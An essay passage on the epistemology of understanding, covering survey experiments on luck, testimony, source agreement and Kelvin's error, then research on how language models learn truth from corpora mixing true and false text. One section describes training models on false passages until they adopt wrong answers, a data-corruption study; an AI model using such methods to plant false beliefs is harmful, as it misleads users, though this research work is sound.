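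Wilkenfeld and his colleagues conclude that people are only weakly sensitive to luck, and no more willing to credit someone with understanding than with knowledge. The second conclusion fits all five experiments. The first is right about environmental luck but understates the effect of hallucinations, which lowered Becky's ratings by more than two points on a seven-point scale. Participants seem to distinguish environmental from intervening luck roughly as Pritchard does for understanding, but they do so for knowledge as well.

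Khalifa pointed out to the researchers that the hallucination story doesn't cleanly test intervening luck, because Becky also has a faulty mind. The story of the hallucinating author avoids this problem, since nothing is wrong with Rebecca. When people had to choose whether she really understood or only thought she did, they split about evenly. Ordinary opinion therefore doesn't clearly support either side on cases like that of Nero and the partygoer.

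The conclusion that people treat knowledge and understanding alike rests largely on the researchers' failure to find differences in small samples. In the first experiment, only about nineteen people rated each statement about each story. The researchers also excluded 132 people who answered comprehension questions incorrectly, though they report that including them would not have changed the pattern. They acknowledge that the samples were small but say the results were consistent across the experiments.

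*Depth and deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo 2015) gives good evidence against the suspicion that the participants simply treated "knows why" and "understands why" as synonyms. In one experiment, 99 people read about a student who learns that an asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs, and only later learns how. When he knew only that the impact was the cause, participants were readier to say that he knew why the dinosaurs died out than that he understood why. In another, ratings of understanding predicted whether participants would consult someone about a computer problem better than ratings of knowledge did, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.68 respectively. So people do distinguish the two words, but mainly by how much a person can explain.

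### Philosophers and everyone else

Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, also recruited philosophers, through philosophy blogs. They showed 582 people one of eight stories and kept the answers of 448. Four stories involved environmental luck, and the other four matched them but left the luck out.

Two of the lucky stories were about understanding-why. One was Pritchard's case of the homeowner and the real firefighter. In the other, a chemist wants to know what caused a reaction and happens to pick up the only instrument nobody has tampered with. Participants rated whether the character understood why the event happened, and then whether she knew that a particular thing, such as faulty wiring, was the cause.

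Across all participants, luck made no detectable difference to ratings of understanding. The homeowner's understanding was rated 5.26 with luck and 5.42 without it, and the chemist's was rated 5.66 with luck and 5.57 without it. Ratings of knowledge were 0.3 to 0.4 points lower with luck, but the researchers could not rule out chance. They then grouped the same participants by philosophical education and, separately, by self-rated expertise in epistemology.

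| Group | Understood why: with luck / without | Knew the cause: with luck / without |
|---|---|---|
| No graduate degree in philosophy | 5.58 / 5.60 | 5.67 / 5.88 |
| Master's degree or PhD in philosophy | 5.35 / 5.24 | 4.73 / 5.49 |
| Low expertise in epistemology (133 people) | 5.67 / 5.80 | 5.74 / 6.03 |
| Moderate expertise (61) | 5.58 / 4.65 | 5.50 / 5.24 |
| High expertise (24) | 4.64 / 5.85 | 3.55 / 5.38 |

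People with graduate degrees in philosophy answered much as Pritchard would. Luck lowered their ratings for knowledge by about three-quarters of a point but did not change their ratings for understanding. Carter and colleagues explain this with the idea of a cognitive achievement, a success that is mainly due to a person's own abilities. On their view, understanding-why is a cognitive achievement, but knowledge need not be. The driver who sees the one real barn has achieved something in this sense, because she succeeds through her eyesight. Their explanation implies that intervening luck would destroy understanding, but they did not test any such cases.

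The evidence that philosophers differ from others is also weaker than it looks in the table. For these two stories, the groups differed in how much luck lowered their ratings for knowledge, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The 24 people who claimed high expertise in epistemology rated both understanding and knowledge lower when luck was involved, which is closer to Grimm's view. Carter and his co-authors suggest that specialists have absorbed the traditional doctrine that understanding is knowledge of causes. But philosophers in general may equally have absorbed the standard verdict on fake barns, which would explain their answers about knowledge without appealing to achievements. People with moderate expertise rated understanding nearly a point higher when luck was involved, which no theory predicts, so a gap of similar size among the 24 specialists is weak evidence.

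The other stories were about knowing how to do something. A man takes the only accurate guide to changing a lightbulb from a shelf of fakes, and another gets instructions for building a kite from the only real expert at a kite club. Here the difference between philosophers and others was clearer. Among people with graduate degrees in philosophy, luck lowered the ratings for knowing that the instructions were right from 5.85 to 4.40, compared with a drop from 5.87 to 5.78 among the rest. But participants were readier to say that the man knew how to change a lightbulb when he had been lucky (5.80) than when he had not (4.93). The researchers suspect that asking about two kinds of knowledge in a row led people to contrast them. Pavese, Henne and Beddor later reported experiments supporting their view that luck undermines knowing how to do something (*Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional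 Action*).

The two studies agree that people without philosophical training generally credit a character with both knowledge and understanding when the only luck is in the surroundings. Wilkenfeld and colleagues therefore suggest treating understanding and knowledge as roughly the same kind of thing, while Carter and his co-authors reply that we must first decide how much weight to give philosophers' answers.

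The studies also asked different questions. Wilkenfeld compared knowing why with understanding why, while Carter compared understanding why with knowing that something was the cause. The philosopher Berit Brogaard has warned that knowledge and understanding can seem to differ only because we are comparing knowledge of one thing with understanding of another. Carter's comparison suits the theory he wanted to test, that understanding why a house burned down is just knowing what caused the fire. But it doesn't show whether the philosophers would also have denied that the homeowner knew why her house burned down.

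### False theories

No published experiment seems to focus on whether people credit someone with understanding when her theory is false. The closest evidence comes from conditions in the experiments on luck and depth. Participants gave Becky very low ratings for both knowledge and understanding when she wrongly thought the hammer had broken the chestnut. Wilkenfeld and colleagues also mention in a footnote to their 2015 paper that some participants read about a man who explained Mercury's orbit with a coherent set of false beliefs, and on average credited him with very little knowledge or understanding.

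These results count against the idea that people ordinarily call any coherent picture understanding. They provide little evidence for or against Elgin's view or de Regt and Gijsbers's, because neither character's beliefs are an idealization or a theory with a record of successful predictions. In a better test, participants would read about Priestley correctly predicting that lead calx would turn into lead, or about a physicist using the ideal gas law, and judge separately whether each understands the particular result and whether each understands the wider subject. *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, by Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues, addresses a related question about explanation rather than understanding.

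### What the answers can settle

Wilkenfeld and his co-authors defend their use of surveys by pointing out that philosophers also appeal to ordinary judgments. Kvanvig asks readers to consider particular cases, and Grimm writes about what "we're tempted to say". The researchers add that we can't work out from our purposes alone how the words ought to function, since each of the four patterns would serve some purpose. Even a philosopher who wants to improve our concepts has to start from the ones people have.

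This defence works for arguments that depend on what people would say. Participants agreed with Kvanvig that the Comanche reader understands, but they did not agree that she lacks knowledge, so his case fails as an argument from ordinary judgments. Grimm was right that our judgments about knowledge and understanding change together, but wrong about what most people would say about Becky.

However, Kvanvig also argues on theoretical grounds that understanding depends on how a person's beliefs fit together and not on where they came from, and the experiments do not address this argument. They also do not address Khalifa's view that scientists must rule out rival explanations before they fully understand something. If most people would say that Fiona, who never ruled out the grounding wire, understands the fire, Khalifa could answer that science requires a higher standard than everyday conversation.

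Philosophers sometimes dismiss survey results because they think training makes their own judgments more reliable. Carter and his co-authors are cautious about this because judgments about thought experiments, unlike eyesight, are hard to check against anything except more judgments of the same kind. They claim only that the difference between kinds of luck is subtle and that trained people may be more likely to notice it. This is plausible, but noticing the difference doesn't show whether it matters to understanding.

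We also don't know how far these results extend beyond Americans and English-speaking philosophers. The University of Pittsburgh's *Geography of Philosophy Reaches Across Cultures, Languages, Religions* describes a project that compared concepts of knowledge, understanding and wisdom in eight regions. If a language has no word that matches "understanding", its speakers' answers to questions about Becky may be little evidence of whether Kvanvig or Grimm is right.

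## Can understanding be gained from sources that are partly wrong?

Survey participants credited Rebecca with understanding the Comanches after she read an accurate book about them. Some philosophers doubt that books or teachers can directly give anyone understanding. Even if they can, most readers have to learn from sources that contain mistakes.

### Telling someone why

If you know that the next train arrives at 4:15, you can give me that knowledge by telling me. Myles Burnyeat argued in 1980 that people do not normally pass on understanding this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher explains how type 2 diabetes works, but her students may still not grasp it as she does. Linda Zagzebski thinks each person has to reach understanding through their own thinking, so a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce it. Pritchard imagines telling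 his young son that faulty wiring burned down their house. The boy believes him but has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why the house burned.

Hills explains the difficulty with her view that understanding consists of abilities, which people acquire through practice. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, illustrates this argument with a penalty kick. A player can follow and believe everything a coach tells him about exactly how to strike the ball, but he will not learn to score without practising.

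In *Testifying Understanding*, Boyd argues that these philosophers have concentrated on things that are hard to understand. Suppose a baseball pitcher deliberately throws four balls too wide to hit, which lets the batter walk to first base. A spectator asks why, and her friend explains that this batter is very good, the next one is weak, and the pitcher's team needs only one more out. Someone new to baseball would have to work out how these facts fit together, but a fan who had never come across the tactic would understand it immediately, because she already grasps the connections that the new information fits into. In an even simpler example from Grimm, you ask a colleague why he is late and understand when he says "traffic".

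On this view, telling someone why something happened can give her understanding if she already has the right concepts, which Pritchard's son lacks. But people also need the right concepts to gain knowledge from what they are told. A child who does not know what a breaker box is cannot learn from a firefighter that one failed, although he can repeat her words.

Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, gives two replies to Hills. The first is that abilities result from understanding and are not part of it. For example, you can predict what a new policy would do because you understand why the climate is warming. This will not persuade anyone who thinks, as Hills does, that grasping an explanation just is being able to reason with it. The second is that people can acquire some abilities without practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge how well done a steak is by comparing it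 with the muscle below the thumb, which gets firmer as they touch the thumb with more fingers. They can do this correctly on the first try. This is a good example, but it works because they could already feel how firm things are, just as the baseball fan already knew the game.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both can accept that one sentence is enough for the fan, and that nobody learns quantum mechanics from one conversation. Their remaining disagreement is largely about what to call "transmission". Gilbertson (2020), in *Understanding by Testimony*, points out that Malfatti defends a liberal conception of transmission on which understanding could pass between people, but gives no positive argument that it does.

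If hearers have to connect what they are told with what they already know, they also have a way to check it.

### Mistakes that do no harm

Malfatti describes a science teacher, Lilith, who does not believe that humans are warming the planet but thinks it is her duty to teach what most scientists believe. She reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and explains them correctly. Her students come to understand why temperatures are rising, although she does not. Malfatti argues that this is possible because Lilith, like the creationist Stella, understands a theory she does not believe. Her mistake does not harm her students because she keeps it out of her lessons.

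Some mistakes are harmless even when they reach the audience. The philosopher Ted Warfield imagines a television viewer who hears that the President is speaking in Utah and concludes that he is not at that day's NATO talks in Brussels. The President is actually just across the border in Nevada, addressing a crowd in Utah. Warfield thinks the viewer still knows that the President is not in Brussels. The report is wrong about which state he is in, but that error doesn't affect whether he is in Brussels.

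### Using one claim to test another

Other mistakes do matter, and a reader who grasps how claims connect can sometimes catch them. Suppose an author writes on one page that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, and on another that people in Sydney celebrate Christmas in summer. A reader who memorizes both sentences may never notice a problem, but one who asks what follows from the first will see that if distance caused the seasons, Sydney and London would have summer at the same time.

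The conflict shows that something is wrong, but not which claim to reject. To decide, the student has to consider what else she would give up by rejecting each one. If people in Sydney did not have summer in December, thousands of travellers, photographs and weather records would have to be wrong. If distance does not cause the seasons, she loses only one explanation, and a better one is available. The Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year. The Earth is also closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter.

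This method relies on the false claim conflicting with something true, but a false account can be consistent throughout. Imagine a history of a kingdom whose author dated every event exactly a hundred years too late. Kings reign for the right number of years, sons are born before their fathers die, and wars end after they begin. A reader could compare every page with every other page without finding a mistake. To find the error, she would need evidence from outside the book, such as a report of an eclipse during one of the battles, because astronomers can calculate when eclipses happened.

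If no other history survived, this reader would have no better alternative, so Elgin's requirements of coherence and reasonableness might not help. According to Malfatti (2020), in *Introduction to the topical collection "True enough?"*, Christoph Baumberger and Georg Brun think that a theory people use to understand something must also answer to the facts. The example of the kingdom's history supports their view.

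Still, coherence is often good evidence. A single author can easily make his story consistent, so its consistency is weak evidence. Consistency between several people's accounts is stronger evidence if those people could easily have contradicted each other.

### When two historians agree

We can calculate how strongly agreement between two sources supports their answer. Suppose a reader wants to know in which of eleven towns two peoples made a treaty, and thinks all eleven equally likely. Two historians, who each get 60% of such questions right, name the same town. To find how likely they are to be right, imagine that they each answer 1,000 such questions.

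If they work independently, both are right on 0.6 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 360 questions, and both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 160. Suppose their mistakes are spread evenly over the ten wrong towns. When both are wrong, they then name the same town only one time in ten, which is 16 times. So they agree on 376 questions and are right on 360 of them:

360/(360 + 16) ≈ 0.96

If there are only two towns to choose from, they always make the same mistake when both are wrong. They agree on all 160 of those questions, and the probability falls to

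360/(360 + 160) ≈ 0.69

If one historian copies the other, they agree on all 1,000 questions and are right on 600, so the probability that an answer they agree on is right is 0.60, the same as for one historian alone.

| How the historians make mistakes | One historian | Two agree | Three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, over ten wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.997 |
| Independently, with one possible wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
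| By copying each other | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Errors cancel out when they are scattered but not when sources share them, so a reader can learn even from historians who are usually wrong. If two historians are each right only 40% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over ten wrong answers, then when they agree they are right with probability 0.82. With only one possible wrong answer, that probability is 0.31, so their agreement is a reason to believe the other answer.

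Partial copying also lowers the probability substantially, from 0.96 to 0.70 if one historian copies the other on half of the questions and works independently on the rest. A reader who sees only their answers cannot tell whether, or how much, one copied the other.

People can also make the same mistake without copying. Many people who have never met think distance from the Sun causes the seasons, because they know it is warmer near a fire. On this question, a hundred independent guesses might be little better than one. So a reader needs to know whether her sources copied each other and whether something could have misled them all in the same way. Researchers have also tested this distinction by training language models on text with different kinds of errors.

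### Kelvin's cooling Earth

Rice and Khalifa argue in *Thank You for Misunderstanding!* that when a community shares a mistake, finding out what is wrong with it can leave the community with a better understanding than it had before. One of their examples is the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who calculated the age of the Earth in the 1860s.

Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as a uniformly hot, solid ball and has been cooling by conduction ever since. Rock gets warmer with depth, and in a ball of this kind the rate at which it does so near the surface gradually falls. The age of the Earth is therefore

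t = T²/(πκG²)

where T is how much hotter than the surface the Earth was at the start, κ is a measure of how quickly heat spreads through rock, and G is the rise in temperature with depth today. Kelvin took T to be about 3,900 degrees Celsius, κ to be 1.18 square millimetres per second, and G to be a degree every 27 metres. These figures give an age of just under 100 million years. A starting temperature of 2,000 degrees would give about 26 million.

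Darwin thought evolution needed hundreds of millions of years, and he called Kelvin's objection that the Earth was too young "probably one of the gravest as yet advanced". The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's mathematics was correct, but he wrongly assumed that the Earth's interior is rigid and uniform.

In Rice and Khalifa's terms, Kelvin misunderstood because some of his central beliefs about why something happened were false. They hold that a misunderstanding has some value if another person gains understanding by correcting it, through a process that reliably turns mistakes into understanding. That person must not assume that the mistaken explanation is right. In ordinary teaching, by contrast, a good teacher passes on something that was already good.

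They describe three ways to make such corrections. The easiest is to treat the false explanation as a possibility, so that "the Earth is young because it cooled as a rigid ball" becomes "the Earth might be young because it cooled as a rigid ball". This is nearly always safe, but it gives little understanding, for the same reason that possibility claims about segregation give little.

Another way is to turn the explanation into a conditional. If the Earth were rigid and uniform, and had started at about 3,900 degrees, it would be about 100 million years old. This conditional is true, and anyone who can derive it understands something about how solid bodies cool. The biologists Thomas Huxley and Alfred Russel Wallace reasoned in a similar way when they considered how fast species would have had to change if Kelvin's figure were correct.

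The most useful response is to find out which explanation is correct. In 1895 John Perry, who had been Kelvin's assistant, dropped Kelvin's assumption that the Earth's interior was rigid and uniform. If heat moves more easily deep inside the Earth, it keeps replacing what the crust loses. The temperature near the surface can then rise steeply with depth for much longer. Perry showed that Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age could be too low by a factor of 100. In 1907 the chemist Bertram Boltwood used radioactive decay to date rocks and obtained ages from about 400 million to over 2 billion years.

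Perry fits Rice and Khalifa's claim well, because he started from Kelvin's calculation and changed one of its assumptions. Radioactivity supports the claim less well. Henri Becquerel discovered it in 1896 while investigating X-rays, and chemists would probably have used it to date rocks even if Kelvin had never written about the Earth. Rice and Khalifa say that a misunderstanding is not valuable just because it causes understanding. Their example is the businessman Roger Babson, who blamed gravity for his sister's drowning and in 1948 founded an organization that went on to fund good research on gravity. His money helped physicists, but they did not learn anything by correcting his ideas.

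The correction also took more than thirty years. In the meantime, many geologists reduced their own estimates to about 100 million years, partly under Kelvin's influence. Someone who compared these estimates in 1890 might therefore have wrongly thought that physics and geology independently supported the same figure.

Rice and Khalifa claim only that such mistakes have some value, not that they are good overall. This qualification matters most for their example of Andrew Wakefield, whose 1998 paper used falsified data to suggest that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine could cause autism. Researchers responded with large studies that showed no link, and one team found that the measles virus was no more common in children with autism than in others. Scientists now have better evidence that the vaccine is safe, but many parents had refused it, and some of their children caught measles. Scientists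 could have done the same studies without the fraudulent paper.

### Luck, skill and a reading list

Suppose three people want to understand how the Comanches came to dominate the southern plains, and most books on the subject in their library are wrong. The first is Kvanvig's reader, who happens to pick an accurate book. The second is a trained historian who reads ten books, notices that six take the same claim from a single memoir, and rejects the claim because it conflicts with trading records. The third is a student who reads the accurate book because her lecturers put it on a reading list.

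If understanding requires only true central beliefs and the ability to reason from them, all three understand the subject. They differ in how they will do when they move on to another one. The lucky reader will probably choose a bad book next time. The historian can recognize a bad book, and the student, who can't, will do well as long as her lecturers can.

The historian also understands the Comanches better than the other two do, even if all three can give the same account of Comanche dominance. She can say what the records would look like if one of the rival accounts were true, and she knows why six authors believed something false. Khalifa would add that she has ruled out the rival accounts.

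The student relies on other people, but so does nearly everyone. Even the historian cannot check most of what she reads outside her field, and a biologist in the 1870s could not check Kelvin's calculation. The important difference between the student and the lucky reader is that the student's success is not an accident. If a different book had been accurate, her lecturers would probably have recommended that one.

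Hazlett's description of learning from testimony fits the student well. He thinks that people who accept something on another person's word depend on that person's credibility, may refer critics to her, and may blame her if she turns out to be wrong. The student can therefore refer anyone who challenges her account to her lecturers. But if she discovers that they never read the books they recommended, she loses her main reason to believe her account, while the historian would still have the trading records.

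The student's position depends on how well her lecturers sort the books. If ten lecturers all took the reading list from the same retired professor, their recommendations are no better than one. She can find this out without becoming a historian, by asking how they chose the books and whether they have ever removed one.

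## What do language models learn from text that mixes truth and error?

Pretraining rewards a language model as much for predicting a false sentence as a true one. The model may still give true statements a higher probability than false ones, and researchers have recently tested two explanations of how this could happen. One is that errors are more varied than truths, and the other is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements.

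### One truth and many errors

The first explanation depends on a link between prediction and compression. A program that gives the next piece of text a probability p can store it in log₂(1/p) bits, so a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Pretraining raises the probability that the model gives to the text in the corpus, so the corpus can be stored in fewer bits.

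Suppose a corpus contains 5,000 algebra problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. A single method produces all the correct answers. If the wrong answers are unrelated slips, with twelve possible for each problem, recording each slip takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, and recording all of them takes nearly 18,000 bits. A model with limited capacity would do better to learn the method and ignore the slips. But if every wrong answer comes from one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, that rule takes no more bits to store than the correct one.

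This suggests that models will favour the truth over scattered errors but not over systematic ones, though that does not strictly follow. Half the solutions in this corpus are wrong, so the best possible predictor gives the correct answer a probability of one half, however it divides the other half among the errors. A model that gives the correct answer a higher probability predicts the corpus slightly worse.

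### How to measure a preference for the truth

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on corpora like this one. His main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong solution. In one version the wrong solutions contain random errors, and in the other they apply the same false rule to every problem of a given type. The main models have between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

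Researchers usually measure a model's preference for the truth by checking whether it gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. This exaggerates the preference when errors vary. If half the answers in a corpus are correct and the rest are divided equally among twelve different errors, a model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error about 4%. It passes every comparison without favoring the truth beyond its share of the corpus.

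Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that his error generator could produce and calculates

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong))

A model that only matches the frequencies in the corpus scores 50%. The last column of the table covers only problems whose correct and wrong answers are equally long, because shorter answers automatically get more probability.

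| Parameters | Random slips: correct answer beats one wrong answer | Random slips: share of correct answer | One false rule: share of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 19% | 47% |
| 12 million | 84% | 32% | 48% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44% | 48% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59% | 49% |

Every model strongly prefers the truth to random slips on the usual test, but on the corrected measure only the largest prefers it, and only modestly. The low shares for small models do not show that they favour errors, because even a 3.5-million-parameter model that Krestnikov trained only on correct arithmetic gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers it had never seen.

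On a second corpus, where each problem appears with either a correct or a wrong solution, the share was also 59% at 86 million parameters. The preference already appeared at 12 million. Models of a different design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scored between 54% and 57%. The effect therefore seems real, but it did not grow with size over that range.

The usual test still helps predict what a model will say. When errors are scattered among many alternatives, the model's most probable answer is more likely to be correct, just as two historians who make scattered mistakes are probably right when they agree. Krestnikov's largest main models solved 53% of test problems after training with random slips and 36% after training with false rules, although half the training solutions were wrong in both cases.

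### Errors that follow a rule

When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of almost every size showed no preference for the truth. Even at 3 billion parameters, they preferred it within about a point of 50% of the time. Krestnikov found something similar in ordinary prose. He consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal parts original and altered paragraphs gave the original a higher probability in only 46–49% of comparisons. The usual test is fair here because each paragraph has only one false version.

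When the false rule is more common than the correct one, the model follows the false one. In the smallest models, the false answer won 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were false, and 90% when 80% were.

In one exception to this pattern, Krestnikov used a false rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct answer's share was 56% for a model with 86 million parameters and 63% for one with 3.5 million. It is therefore too strong to say that models never favour the truth over a consistent error, though he has no explanation for this result.

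Krestnikov also tested the compression explanation more directly by making the false rule longer, replacing its one fixed amount with a table of 4, 16 or 64 different amounts. If models favour whatever takes less space to store, the truth's share should have risen as the table grew, but in models with 86 million parameters it fell from 56% to between 51% and 53%. He has withdrawn his earlier claim that the preference for the truth increases with the complexity of the false alternative.

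Whether the model could predict the wrong answer did make a difference. With 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 55% when Krestnikov picked the wrong answers at random, and 43% when a digit in the problem determined them. This may mean that predictable errors became more probable, or only that these models were less sure of their arithmetic, and we cannot tell which from his records. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that the digit determined. The result is compatible with the compression explanation, since a model does not have to store a wrong answer that it can work out from the problem, but Krestnikov treats compression as his motivation for the experiments, not as something he measured.

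### True statements near other true statements

In real text, the statements around a claim may also help a model sort truth from error. In 2024 Nitish Joshi, Javier Rando and colleagues suggested that models learn to imitate different types of speaker, some truthful and some not. A model could infer the type from the wording, since encyclopedias and casual social media posts use different language.

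Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, asked whether a model could learn to separate truth from falsehood without clues from wording. They built a toy dataset in which each example lists two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct in most examples and random in the rest.

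A model that has learned the correct attributes can use the first pair to predict the second. If it reads "capital of France, Paris", it should be confident that Churchill is British. If it reads "capital of France, Rome", the next attribute could be anything. With many possible attributes, the number of bits a model saves by keeping track of whether the example is true is

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

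where ρ is the proportion of true examples. The saving is a whole bit when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even when 99% of the training examples were true, the researchers' small models learned to separate true examples from false ones. They memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but a simple probe could not detect from their internal states whether the first pair was true until about 7,500 batches.

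The researchers explain how this can work in a one-layer model. On reading "Paris", the model adds the attribute it has stored for the capital of France to its internal state and subtracts the attribute it has just read. The two cancel out if they match, but otherwise both remain and make the state larger. Normalization then rescales every state to the same size. After a true pair, the prediction for Churchill makes up a larger share of the state, so it is stronger. The researchers proved that in their simplified model, a flat boundary can separate true from false pairs after normalization but not before.

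Separating truth from falsehood in this way does not make a model more truthful. In the toy world, the model has learned to use the distinction to continue false text with more false text, so it lowers the probability of the correct second attribute after a false first pair.

Larger models behave similarly. When Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, was asked about someone's language, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. A probe of its internal states could still separate true from false statements with over 95% accuracy. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted these states toward those for true statements, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences.

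They also tested copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different stages of pretraining. The proportion of facts it completed correctly rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 82% at step 80,000 and then levelled off. The difference in its confidence after true and false sentences kept growing, as it did in the toy model. But they found no evidence that normalization produced the separation in Pythia, so large models may use a different mechanism.

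The explanation also assumes that false statements cluster in real text. As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues cite a corpus of 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled whether each event happened. Pairs of events from the same article were both labelled as not having happened about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because the labels describe how an article presents an event, not whether the article is accurate. An article that correctly reports that two meetings did not take place would add to this clustering without containing an error.

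A more basic limitation is that "truth" in the toy world means only the attribute usually paired with a subject. If most examples gave Rome as the capital of France, the model would presumably treat "Paris" as the error.

### What is true and what sounds true

Most true statements also sound true, so researchers need unusual examples to tell whether a model is tracking truth or plausibility. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) first gave models correctly labeled examples of obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". They then asked about claims whose plausibility is misleading. One test had 287 items such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which sounds false but is true. Another had 277 items based on common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

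These tests used saved copies of four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. During pretraining, the models repeatedly switched between answering according to what is true and according to what sounds true, instead of improving steadily. This continued even after trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

The clearest figures come from an arithmetic test in the same study. The example sums have the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the next sum breaks the sequence. OLMo3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, got 81% right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

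The models' scores on ordinary tests, including tests of general knowledge, were stable, so these changes probably do not mean that the models kept learning and forgetting facts about Mercury. The obvious examples fit both "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true", and a model has to settle on one of these rules. A low score may therefore mean that the model adopted the wrong rule, not that it lacked the facts.

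Wen and colleagues suggest that general problem-solving methods compete with shallower ones for a model's limited capacity, and that the text the model has recently seen affects which one it uses. In a small experiment, they continued training OLMo3-32B on passages chosen to encourage one or the other, and its behaviour on the arithmetic test became stable in the intended direction. They did not try this on the truth tests. Larger models used the better rule more often, but still switched on harder tasks.

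Testing only the final version of a model could therefore give a misleading result, because a model that distinguishes truth from plausibility at the end of training might not have done so a few billion tokens earlier.

### How much false text changes an answer?

Developers also continue training existing models on new text, which may contradict what the models have learned. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 questions with well-established answers and wrote a plausible wrong answer for each, such as "ball" instead of "puck" for the rubber object that hockey players hit. They trained the models on passages that gave either the right answer or the wrong one, in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic writing.

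When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer to 5–9% of questions. This rose to 27–33% when half the passages were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. The detailed results do not support the abstract's claim that the figure was over 55% whenever at least half the passages were false. The proportion of unclear answers changed little, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones. Models often remained stable for long periods, then suddenly switched to the false answer.

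These percentages refer to passages about the 52 questions, because the new training text contained nothing else. They do not show what would happen if 10% of a whole corpus were false. For a topic that few people write about, a handful of inaccurate pages could make up most of the relevant text but only a tiny part of the corpus.

At 50%, the Qwen models gave the true answer more often than the false one, whereas Krestnikov's models showed no preference between a correct rule and a false one that appeared equally often. The Qwen models probably differed because they had already learned the correct answers in their original pretraining.

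Churina and her co-authors define a model's "belief" as whichever of the two answers it gives a higher probability. This is convenient to measure but a poor substitute for belief in the ordinary sense, partly because the preference depends to some extent on the language of the question. A person who came to believe that hockey players hit a ball would say so in any language she spoke. When the researchers asked the models the same questions in Russian, correct answers also became rarer, but the models more often gave unclear answers instead of the false one they had learned in English.

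Context also affects a model's answers. If two false sentences in the prompt make Llama 3 less likely to state that someone speaks French, it would be odd to conclude that the model's belief about the person has changed. A model's answers show how it continues a particular kind of text, and researchers need other evidence to tell whether it treats the same claim as true elsewhere.

Churina and colleagues asked the models to justify their false answers. After a few hundred steps of training, a model could explain its false answer about the atomic number of helium by saying that helium has four protons (it has two). After more than 1,000 steps, it still gave the false answer, but its justifications had become repetitive and fragmented. A model can therefore keep preferring an answer after it can no longer say anything sensible about it, which is a reason not to treat the preference as understanding.

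### When errors conflict with other text

Most of the facts in these experiments have few connections to other facts. A model can learn that hockey players hit a ball without changing much else, and little contradicts Krestnikov's false rule for expanding brackets. In real text, the idea that distance from the Sun causes the seasons conflicts with every report of a hot Christmas in Sydney. If a model learned these connections, consistent errors might become harder to reconcile with the rest of what it had learned.

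Krestnikov tried a version of this by adding steps to the problems that checked the results of a false rule against another area of mathematics. In the smallest models, the correct answer then won 71% of comparisons, up from 47%. In the 86-million-parameter models it won 61%, up from 51%. He measured only the comparisons, not the corrected share, so these gains may come partly or wholly from the models splitting probability among several wrong answers. They are the only evidence in the four studies on whether a model can use one claim to test another.

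## Can a language model hold a connected but false picture?

An ordinary corpus contains the idea that distance from the Sun causes the seasons, but also plenty of text that contradicts it. Researchers can remove such contradictions in two ways. They can train a model only on text from before a certain date, when nobody had yet corrected the errors of the time, or they can train an existing model further on invented documents that all agree with a false claim. Krestnikov's models showed almost no preference for the truth over consistent errors, so both methods could make a model repeat falsehoods. But repeating falsehoods does not show that a model can reason from one to another, as Juncker reasoned from phlogiston.

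### Models that have read only old text

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text came from digitized books in Harvard's library. To avoid introducing modern ideas when teaching the model to answer questions, they used example answers containing only words from a particular old passage and a short list of words such as "the".

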